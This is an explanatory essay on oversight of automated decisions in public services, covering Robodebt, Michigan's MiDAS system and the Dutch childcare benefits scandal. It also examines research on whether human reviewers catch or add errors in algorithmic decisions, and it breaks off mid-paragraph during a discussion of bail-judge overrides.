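# Oversight of Automated Decisions in High-Stakes Public Services

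## What is an automated public decision, and who can oversee it?

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as whether someone receives a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and whether an investigator opens a fraud case. Software now helps make many of these decisions and makes some on its own. In an automated decision, software determines the outcome without an official judging the case. In decision support, software gives an official a score, recommendation or summary, and the official decides. Governments often regulate both together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal agencies, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", whether it uses fixed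 rules, statistics or machine learning. The distinction still matters for oversight because it determines whether anyone looks at a case before the decision affects the person.

### From an official's judgement to a fixed rule

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) follows Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in setting out a range of four arrangements: no algorithm, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome.

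Before the mid-1960s, Dutch officials decided student grants without an algorithm. They judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes them estimating the incomes of small shopkeepers who kept poor accounts.

A prediction, usually a score, gives an official information about a person but leaves the decision to the official. In March 2011, Kentucky introduced a new risk score for defendants awaiting trial. It assigned points for twelve facts, such as seven points for a new charge while an earlier case was pending and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. The judge learned the category but not the number, and then decided on bail.

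In June of that year, the state legislature added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, but the recommendation changed judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares defendants with 13 points, who now received the recommendation, to those with 14, who did not. She estimates that the recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases.

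Dutch speeding fines are an example of automated decisions in which a rule determines the outcome. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding car could let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. Under the system that replaced this one, a camera photographs the licence plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers send out a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. An official with any power to judge the case sees it only if the driver appeals.

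Where a system sits on this range depends on what officials actually do, which may differ from their formal role. By the early 1980s, Bovens and Zouridis report, the Dutch grants officers were still formally responsible for every application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. The system was formally decision support but came close to making automated decisions. Laws on "solely" automated decisions have to draw their line among cases like this.

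### Why agencies automate, and what happens to discretion

The most obvious reason is volume. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million returns a year and that software decides about 90 percent of them. In Dutch child benefit, which has just under 2 million claimants, software decided 77 percent of applications in 2014. Officials handle the rest, such as tax returns that look like a fraud risk and applications for children born abroad about whom the databases hold too little information.

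Agencies also automate to cut costs, which can mean spending less on administration or less on benefits. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists the goals that American benefits agencies give for their systems, including less paperwork for staff, shorter backlogs, less fraud and lower programme spending. An agency has good reason to want an accurate system if it is trying to make administration cheaper, but less reason to look for people it wrongly turned away if it is trying to reduce spending on benefits.

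The question of consistency leads back to an older argument about officials' discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors, who deal directly with citizens and have real latitude in what they give or impose. This latitude is called street-level discretion. The Dutch grants office shows why people both distrust and value it. Officials there decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department, after seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. But the officials also knew most of their students and sometimes called them to ask how they were getting on.

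Green (2022) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that officials must treat everyone alike, which calls for rules, but must also respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for judgement. More of one means less of the other. Software seems to offer a way to resolve this tension in favour of rules. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, but he also points to high error rates and bias in systems that governments have used.

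Automation reduces discretion, but it also moves some of it to the people who build the systems. To turn a statute into code, they have to define vague terms, choose the data and decide which cases go to a person. Zouridis and colleagues regard these builders as the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never see an individual case. A programmer's misreading of the law affects everyone to whom the rule applies, whereas a prejudiced grants officer could harm only the students whose cases he handled.

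### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how large the loss would be, how soon it would occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the affected person could do without the service in the meantime.

A wrongly issued speeding fine scores low on all of them for most drivers, because a refund makes up for the mistake. Pre-trial detention scores high. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. No later ruling can give him back that time. Even after a few days in jail, a person can lose their job. People in jail are also more likely to plead guilty, so a decision meant to cover only the wait for trial can affect the verdict.

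Benefits and care fall between these cases or beyond them, depending on the service. Back payment can restore a cash benefit in full, but the claimant's rent still falls due during the wait. Losing health cover is worse, because treatment that comes half a year late is not equivalent to treatment given on time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite cases in which people who wrongly lost their cover suffered lasting illness or died.

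Canada's directive on automated decisions, as it stood in April 2024, graded decisions in four levels, from those whose impacts are "reversible and brief" to those whose impacts are "irreversible and perpetual". A separate questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, determines each system's level.

A decision reversed in law may also remain in the computer system. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a decision that the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Meanwhile, other agencies draw on the same data. The income figure that the tax authority determines goes into a national database, where bodies that run means-tested schemes retrieve it.

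### Two kinds of wrong decision, and two kinds of error

A wrongful refusal denies a person something they are entitled to under the rules, or imposes a penalty or detention that the rules do not support. A wrongful grant gives a benefit to someone who does not qualify, or spares someone a penalty or detention that was due under the rules.

The two kinds of error do not come to light equally often. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear, but nobody will ever know if the judge jails a defendant who would have appeared. McKay points out that this imbalance may push officials towards harshness. A bail decision rests on a prediction, while entitlement to a benefit usually rests on facts such as income, age or residence. A wrongful benefit refusal can therefore be detected in principle, but only if someone reopens the file.

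Errors also differ in how many decisions they affect. A one-off mistake affects a single case, as when a clerk mistypes an income or an official takes a dislike to an applicant. A systematic error is one fault in a rule, a dataset or a program that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Systematic errors can occur without a computer. Zouridis and colleagues attribute the smaller grants for women who could supposedly sew to an informal code that officials shared.

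Software applies such errors more consistently, though. When designers coded the travel-expense rules of the Dutch Student Finance Act, they had to choose a reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. An official who doubted that reading might sometimes have departed from it, but the program could not. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that when coded rules fail, the harm is larger than when people misapply rules by hand, the cause is harder to trace, and the error is harder to contest and fix. Oversight that corrects one person's case can therefore fix a one-off mistake, but it leaves a systematic error in place for everyone else.

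### The checks a case meets

**Approval of the system** comes before any case. Senior officials, ministers or a legislature decide whether the agency may use the software and on what conditions. They can see the design, the data and the test results, but not the people the system will affect, and only they can stop it before it does harm. The Canadian directive of April 2024 required the department's most senior civil servant to approve systems at the third of four impact levels, and the Treasury Board to approve those at the fourth. Green uses the term "institutional oversight" for control over whether and how an agency uses a system, as opposed to control over single decisions. He would go further than the directive by making agencies justify each system in writing and win public approval before they use it.

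In **human review**, an official examines the software's output in one case, before or after the decision takes effect. The official sees the file and the score or recommendation, and can override the result (replace it with a different one) but cannot change the rule that produced it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, give the example of employment services. A senior decision-maker chooses an algorithm that predicts each job-seeker's prospects and recommends, say, a training course. Caseworkers in many regions then make the final choice for each person, often without knowing exactly what goals the algorithm is supposed to serve. Reviewers may also see only some of the cases. Where software decides the easy ones, as in Dutch tax, it also selects which cases reach an official.

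The best-known weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss problems it does not flag. A caseworker shows this bias by confirming a refusal that a payslip in the file contradicts, or by never opening the payslip because no warning appeared on the screen. Green's reading of the research on how often reviewers catch errors is discouraging.

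**Appeal** depends on the affected person, who must know about the decision, understand it well enough to dispute it, and act. The challenge goes to another official inside the agency (internal review) or to an independent tribunal or court. Whoever hears it can consider the person's own evidence, which the software may never have had, and can replace the decision. A court can also rule that the agency misread the law, as happened with the Dutch travel expenses, and so affect other cases. In the United States, people who lose benefits generally have a right to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that these officers often defer to the system, or find that it has replaced every other standard they could use.

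In a **quality audit**, the agency's own staff draw a sample of decisions, including those that nobody has challenged, and work each one out again. Because they see many cases side by side, they can notice recurring errors. They can correct the cases in the sample, but to change the program they have to persuade the people who own it. An audit differs from counting output. Zouridis and colleagues observe that managers in highly automated agencies tend to check only how much is produced, and an agency can meet every speed target while its decisions are wrong.

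**Outside inquiry** usually comes last, often after years of harm. A parliamentary committee, an ombudsman, a national auditor or a public commission can demand documents from several agencies and question the ministers and designers whom appellants don't meet. These bodies can explain how a failure happened, but they can usually only recommend changes, and the agency or the legislature has to make them. One Dutch parliamentary enquiry into government IT concluded that politicians and policymakers had been far more enthusiastic than realistic about large systems.

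### What happens after an error

How well these checks work depends partly on what officials expect to happen when a mistake is discovered. In a blame-focused response, the agency finds the person at fault and punishes them. For example, it disciplines a caseworker who approved a refusal based on a false data match. An agency with a learning-focused response would look for the conditions that produced the error and change them. It would ask why the match was false, why nothing on the screen indicated this, and how many minutes the caseworker had for the file.

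The prospect of blame can affect how people decide. According to McKay, Albright's explanation for the Kentucky result is that once the legislature had recommended release, it would take some of the blame from the judge if a release ended badly. Green fears that blame will shift the other way, with the agency and the vendor choosing a faulty system, adding a human reviewer at the end, and leaving that reviewer to answer for the harm.

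## What went wrong in Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Much of the debate about automated public decisions goes back to three failures, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. They overlapped in time and began in much the same way. An agency believed it had overpaid people on benefits and demanded repayment from many thousands who owed nothing or far less than it claimed. Courts, auditors and public inquiries have since examined the files, and their findings show which checks were missing.

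### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated debt-collection system that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Department of Human Services used it to look for overpayments dating back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

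Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to do by hand. Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants report their earnings fortnightly. The tax office's figure is the total an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The software compared the two. Where they disagreed and nobody supplied better information, it divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

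Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Under a simplified version of the Australian rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Her actual income of zero entitled her to A$600 a fortnight, but the system uses the A$500 average, which would have entitled her to only A$400. It bills her for the A$200 difference in each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

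Averaging gives the right answer for a person whose pay hardly changes. But the benefits existed to support people without standard full-time hours, including students. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that these people are unlikely to have steady pay, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

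Before Robodebt, a mismatch gave staff a reason to investigate, and they could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed that step and left the claimant to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or could not produce the payslips, the average became the evidence for the debt. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the claimant, who might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier to show that she did not owe the money.

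In late 2014, before any case arose, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The government also overrode this check, going ahead without changing the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, revealed this.

Later warnings were public, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy criticism. Whiteford told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought then that the government could not possibly be doing it. Tribunal members rejected averaged debts in individual cases, but the scheme continued. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, notes that the Commission's report contains damning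 comments on two bodies that might have stepped in, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

Litigation ended Robodebt. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

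According to *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, by the law firm Maurice Blackburn, the government admitted that it had lacked a proper legal basis for claiming at least A$1.7 billion in debts from about 400,000 people, and promised to refund roughly A$751 million. The larger figure measures debt claimed without a legal basis, though it is sometimes misread as the amount of false debt. Some of those people had probably been overpaid, but an average cannot show which ones.

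A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission later found new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, which led the government to announce another A$475 million in compensation in September 2025. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement to replace the first (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

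### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency used it partly to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Under state law, an overpayment counts as fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation. A fraud finding added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.

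The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process step by step. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed in March appeared to have been working while on benefits. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period.

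The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The listed answers to the second question included "I needed the money". The program classified anyone who chose that answer as having committed fraud, even if they had denied any intention to deceive when answering the first question. It did the same to anyone who did not reply within 10 days, or 14 by post.

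Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so its notices went to people who had moved or no longer checked their online benefits account. The emails mentioned correspondence but not fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, the agency kept using the same addresses. If a person did not appeal within 30 days of the finding, the system demanded payment and then intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could later take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire in her online account, received a bill for US$7,095 in benefits and US$28,380 in penalties.

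A federal appeals court was less critical of this than the district judge. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), it held that Cahoo and three others had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before the agency took any money. It granted two agency supervisors immunity because no clearly established law showed that these procedures were inadequate, but it did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

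The agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings without an examiner's review, usually at night. Staff decided some cases, but they followed the same decision trees as the program. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, wanted more fraud findings and complained that staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination because it is viewed as too punitive". But even CSG advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, according to the District Court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. Under that proposal, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which could have discouraged disagreement.

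The error rates for MiDAS come from a review by Michigan's unemployment agency of its own fraud findings. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), in the trade-union newspaper Michigan Building Trades, reported that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases in an early batch. Newspapers still quote the resulting figure of 93 percent. The full review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which it had passed the case to an investigator.

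A reversed fraud finding did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency says that most of these claimants had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, which cannot show whether a claimant committed fraud. Still, MiDAS was meant partly to decide who had committed fraud, and reviewers overturned most of its fraud findings.

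The 44 percent reversal rate matters as much as the 85 percent rate because staff had been involved in those decisions. About halfway through that part of the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals to wages averaged over a quarter. The investigators had relied on the same unreliable figures as MiDAS.

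It is also hard to tell which findings were automated. In one lawsuit the agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent might have been, but the figures in its own review imply 64 percent. A case passed through several stages, and a clerk might have handled only one. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the computer log marked the final steps as "batch", the term for an automatic change. Those steps took place within seconds of each other, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

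Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. The District Court could not establish exactly when he gave the advice or to which director, according to its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. An outside warning came in April 2014, within seven months of the launch, when an administrative law judge blamed a fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", as Government Technology reports. A year later, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

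Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. In August the agency's director turned off automated fraud decisions after her staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, but she maintained that the practice was lawful. In November the US Department of Labor formally found that Michigan had broken federal rules by letting software determine intent and by relying on spread-out wages. The state was still collecting old debts in January 2017, when a federal judge ordered it to stop pursuing claimants whose cases its staff had not individually reviewed and confirmed, according to the Associated Press (2017).

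The agency said it refunded more than US$20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, a state court approved a US$20 million settlement in a separate class action (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Only about 3,000 people shared it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Claimants had to sue within six months of first losing money, and most had missed that deadline. The lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had challenged a bill for US$19,910 on time and sent in his information, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later, it declared its own findings void (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022).

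### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a much smaller role in the Dutch scandal than in Robodebt or MiDAS, and officials played a much larger one. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settles the final amount afterwards. Parents pay part of the cost themselves. Public anger over benefit fraud by organised gangs in 2013 put the authority under pressure to be stricter.

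From that year it used a risk classification model, a statistical program trained on past applications to identify those likely to contain errors. As a form of decision support, the model scored new applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

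One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had separately used nationality to search for organised fraud, and that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

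The Dutch debts were so large because the tax authority read the childcare legislation as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of care, including their own share, lost the entire allowance for the year. For example, a family with a childcare bill of €10,000 and an allowance of €8,000 might have been able to prove payments of only €9,500. A proportionate rule might have taken back 5 percent of the allowance, or €400, but the tax authority would have demanded all €8,000. Parents whom it also labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent could not get an ordinary payment plan, so they owed the whole sum at once.

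In the Dutch case, no one was willing to ask whether the repayment demanded was proportionate to the mistake. Officials believed the law forbade them to consider this, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, agreed with them for years. Even parents who appealed as far as they could were therefore likely to lose.

Officials also stopped payments to whole groups. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and cut off around 300 families who used it, before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this in a 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), and called for compensation. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors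 did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

Journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials in public, and its report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law. It held the tax authority, the cabinet, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. The government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each. Statistics Netherlands counted more than a thousand children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care, although the count alone cannot show that the debts were the reason.

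The repayment rule would have ruined people in the Dutch scandal even without the risk model, so the accounts that often call it a disaster of artificial intelligence overstate the software's role. The rule turned a gap of a few hundred euros into a debt of thousands, however a family had come to the authority's attention. The families in Eindhoven, for example, lost their payments because officials suspected their childminding agency. The model exposed people to scrutiny because of their nationality, which was wrong whatever the scrutiny found. Under a proportionate repayment rule, it would still have led to discriminatory checks, but the bills would have been much smaller.

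### What the three share and where they differ

All three systems decided against people when information was missing. In Australia, the government used a person's average income to calculate the debt if a payslip was missing. Michigan treated an unanswered questionnaire as intent to defraud, and in the Netherlands a missing receipt could cost a family its whole allowance. People on low incomes often change jobs and addresses, and few keep years of paperwork. More accurate software would not have helped much unless the agencies also changed how they handled doubtful cases.

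People inside each government saw the problem, and in Australia they saw it before the scheme began. The lawyers in Canberra, Geskey in Michigan and Palmen in the Netherlands could give advice but had no power to stop the schemes. In Michigan, staff warnings eventually led the director to switch off the automated decisions, but claimants had already sued by then.

The systems differed most in how much they left to officials. MiDAS could take a case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund, Robodebt calculated a debt unless the claimant intervened, and the Dutch model only picked files for inspection. The Dutch case was still not the mildest, which suggests that automation itself was not the main danger. The harm did not depend on advanced technology either. The judge in Cahoo's case described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central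 operation was simple division.

Of the three governments, only Michigan reviewed its decisions one by one, so only Michigan has a measured error rate. Australia cancelled the averaged debts without working out what each person had owed, and the Dutch government offered a standard minimum payment. These remedies were quicker for the victims and, after years of delay, probably right, but as a result nobody knows how often either system was wrong.

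## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by giving an official the final say. This did little good in Michigan, where the agency later reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings that involved an investigator. But MiDAS was unusually bad, and one agency's figures are not enough to judge how well human review works in general. Researchers have looked for broader evidence in experiments, court records and a child-protection hotline. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some studies measure whether people follow the software and others measure whether decisions improve when people depart from it.

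### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions about benefits and gets 50 of them wrong. An official reviews every decision and corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 20. But she also mistakenly overturns 5 percent of the 950 right ones, which adds about 48 new errors. The total rises from 50 errors to about 68, even though she caught most of the software's mistakes.

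She made things worse because right decisions outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she had far more chances to spoil a decision than to repair one. In general, let *w* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer correctly overturns, and *f* the share of right decisions that she wrongly overturns. Per decision, review removes *cw* errors and adds *f*(1 − *w*). It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

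*c* / *f* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if the rate of correct overturning, divided by the rate of wrongful overturning, exceeds the ratio of right to wrong decisions. In the example, the first ratio is 60 / 5, or 12, and the second is 19. To reduce errors overall, the official would have to cut her wrongful overturning to about 3 percent or catch more than 95 percent of the system's errors.

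The same official would be very useful alongside worse software. If the software got 20 percent of 1,000 decisions wrong, right decisions would outnumber wrong ones by only 4 to 1, and her review would cut the errors from 200 to 120. Michigan's reviewers reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone. On those figures, an examiner who tossed a coin to decide whether to overturn each finding would have reduced the number of errors. As software gets better, a reviewer has to be better at telling right decisions from wrong ones to improve on it.

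The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If leaving a wrongful refusal in place does three times as much harm as granting a benefit by mistake, an official who reviews only refusals needs a ratio of just over 6 instead of 19, and the official in the example would be worth having. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two errors, and that depends on what the benefit is for and how long a wrongly refused person can manage without it.

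Counting overrides doesn't show whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes, because the count doesn't separate correct overrides from incorrect ones. Prison staff in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. They agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Staff don't record their own judgement before they see the program's assessment, and then they click one button to confirm it or another to change it. This could well encourage them to agree. But the 18 percent figure doesn't prove that they missed mistakes they could have caught. When few people reoffend, even a good tool will flag many who won't, and the file may not show which ones they are.

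### Do people follow the software too readily?

The idea of automation bias comes largely from studies of aviation and medicine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether it also appears in public administration. Their participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to dismiss one of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The instructions described the score as 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or middling written evaluation, while one of the other two had the worst evaluation.

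Half the participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. In two experiments with 1,509 members of the public, the two groups dismissed the low-scoring teacher at similar rates, 11.1 percent with the algorithm and 10.5 percent with the consultants. If people trusted machines too much, the rate should have been higher with the algorithm. In a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm and 8.6 percent followed the consultants.

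The civil servants had reason to be wary of algorithms, because they answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. A third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two kinds of advice was small enough to be due to chance.

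Evidence against the score was also easier to find than in real review. It appeared beside the score in a small table, whereas a benefits officer usually has to open the file and look for it. And because nobody could say which teacher deserved to lose their job, overriding the score did not necessarily mean catching a mistake. A participant who believed the claim of 95 percent accuracy had a good reason to follow the score.

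A 2024 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to testing oversight, because one of the systems in its experiment did discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models took them into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

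The researchers then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, as employers or as lenders. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. About a third of them worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model and a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

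The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. This weak influence still changed whether they favoured men or women. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair system treated men and women alike, and those with the discriminatory system favoured men. Germans kept their advantage even under the fair system.

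A short summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not show that professionals obey machines blindly, an impression the summary might give. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system than they did by using their own judgement.

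Officials at work also seem hard to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Showing admissions officers a score that the researchers knew to be bad would have been unfair to applicants, so they built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73 percent of applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

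If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, applicants would have done noticeably better when the higher score came up. Their chance of admission rose by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the university admitted so few people that even a small effect could matter. The margin of error leaves room for an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise the chance of admission from roughly 4 percent to 5 for applicants on whom the models disagreed. Still, the officers were clearly not just following the scores.

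Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the score or took it seriously but made allowances for small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and the officers also had essays and letters to read. The experiment cannot show whether the officers caught errors either, since there is no objectively correct answer to who should be admitted.

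Judges show similar independence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts. They found that judges often overrode the scores, that the scores had modest effects on decisions, and that there was no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, for example, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time. The literature search was not exhaustive, and nearly all of the evidence comes from a few tools in American courts. But together with the Dutch and European experiments, the review suggests that blind deference is less common than many critics of automated decisions fear.

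### Do overrides improve decisions?

Independence helps the people affected only if officials depart from the software in the right cases. The most encouraging field study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), examined staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Some of the scores were wrong. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the software had miscalculated information about earlier contact with child welfare services, but staff could see the correct information in their data systems. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

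This is good evidence that experienced staff can tell some bad scores from good ones. In the formula, *c* was higher than *f*. Whether their overrides reduced total errors depends on how much higher *c* was and how many scores were wrong to begin with.

Bail decisions allow a more direct test, because researchers can later see whether a released defendant came to court or was arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined overrides in a large American city where judges received a risk score and a recommendation. A judge may release more people than the algorithm recommends because she is more lenient, which is not a mistake, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants.

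If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, 14 of those released might miss court or get arrested. If only 11 would have done so had the algorithm chosen the 70, the judge's choices led to three extra failures at the same release rate. Nobody knows how the people she jailed would have behaved, but the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from how similar defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them.

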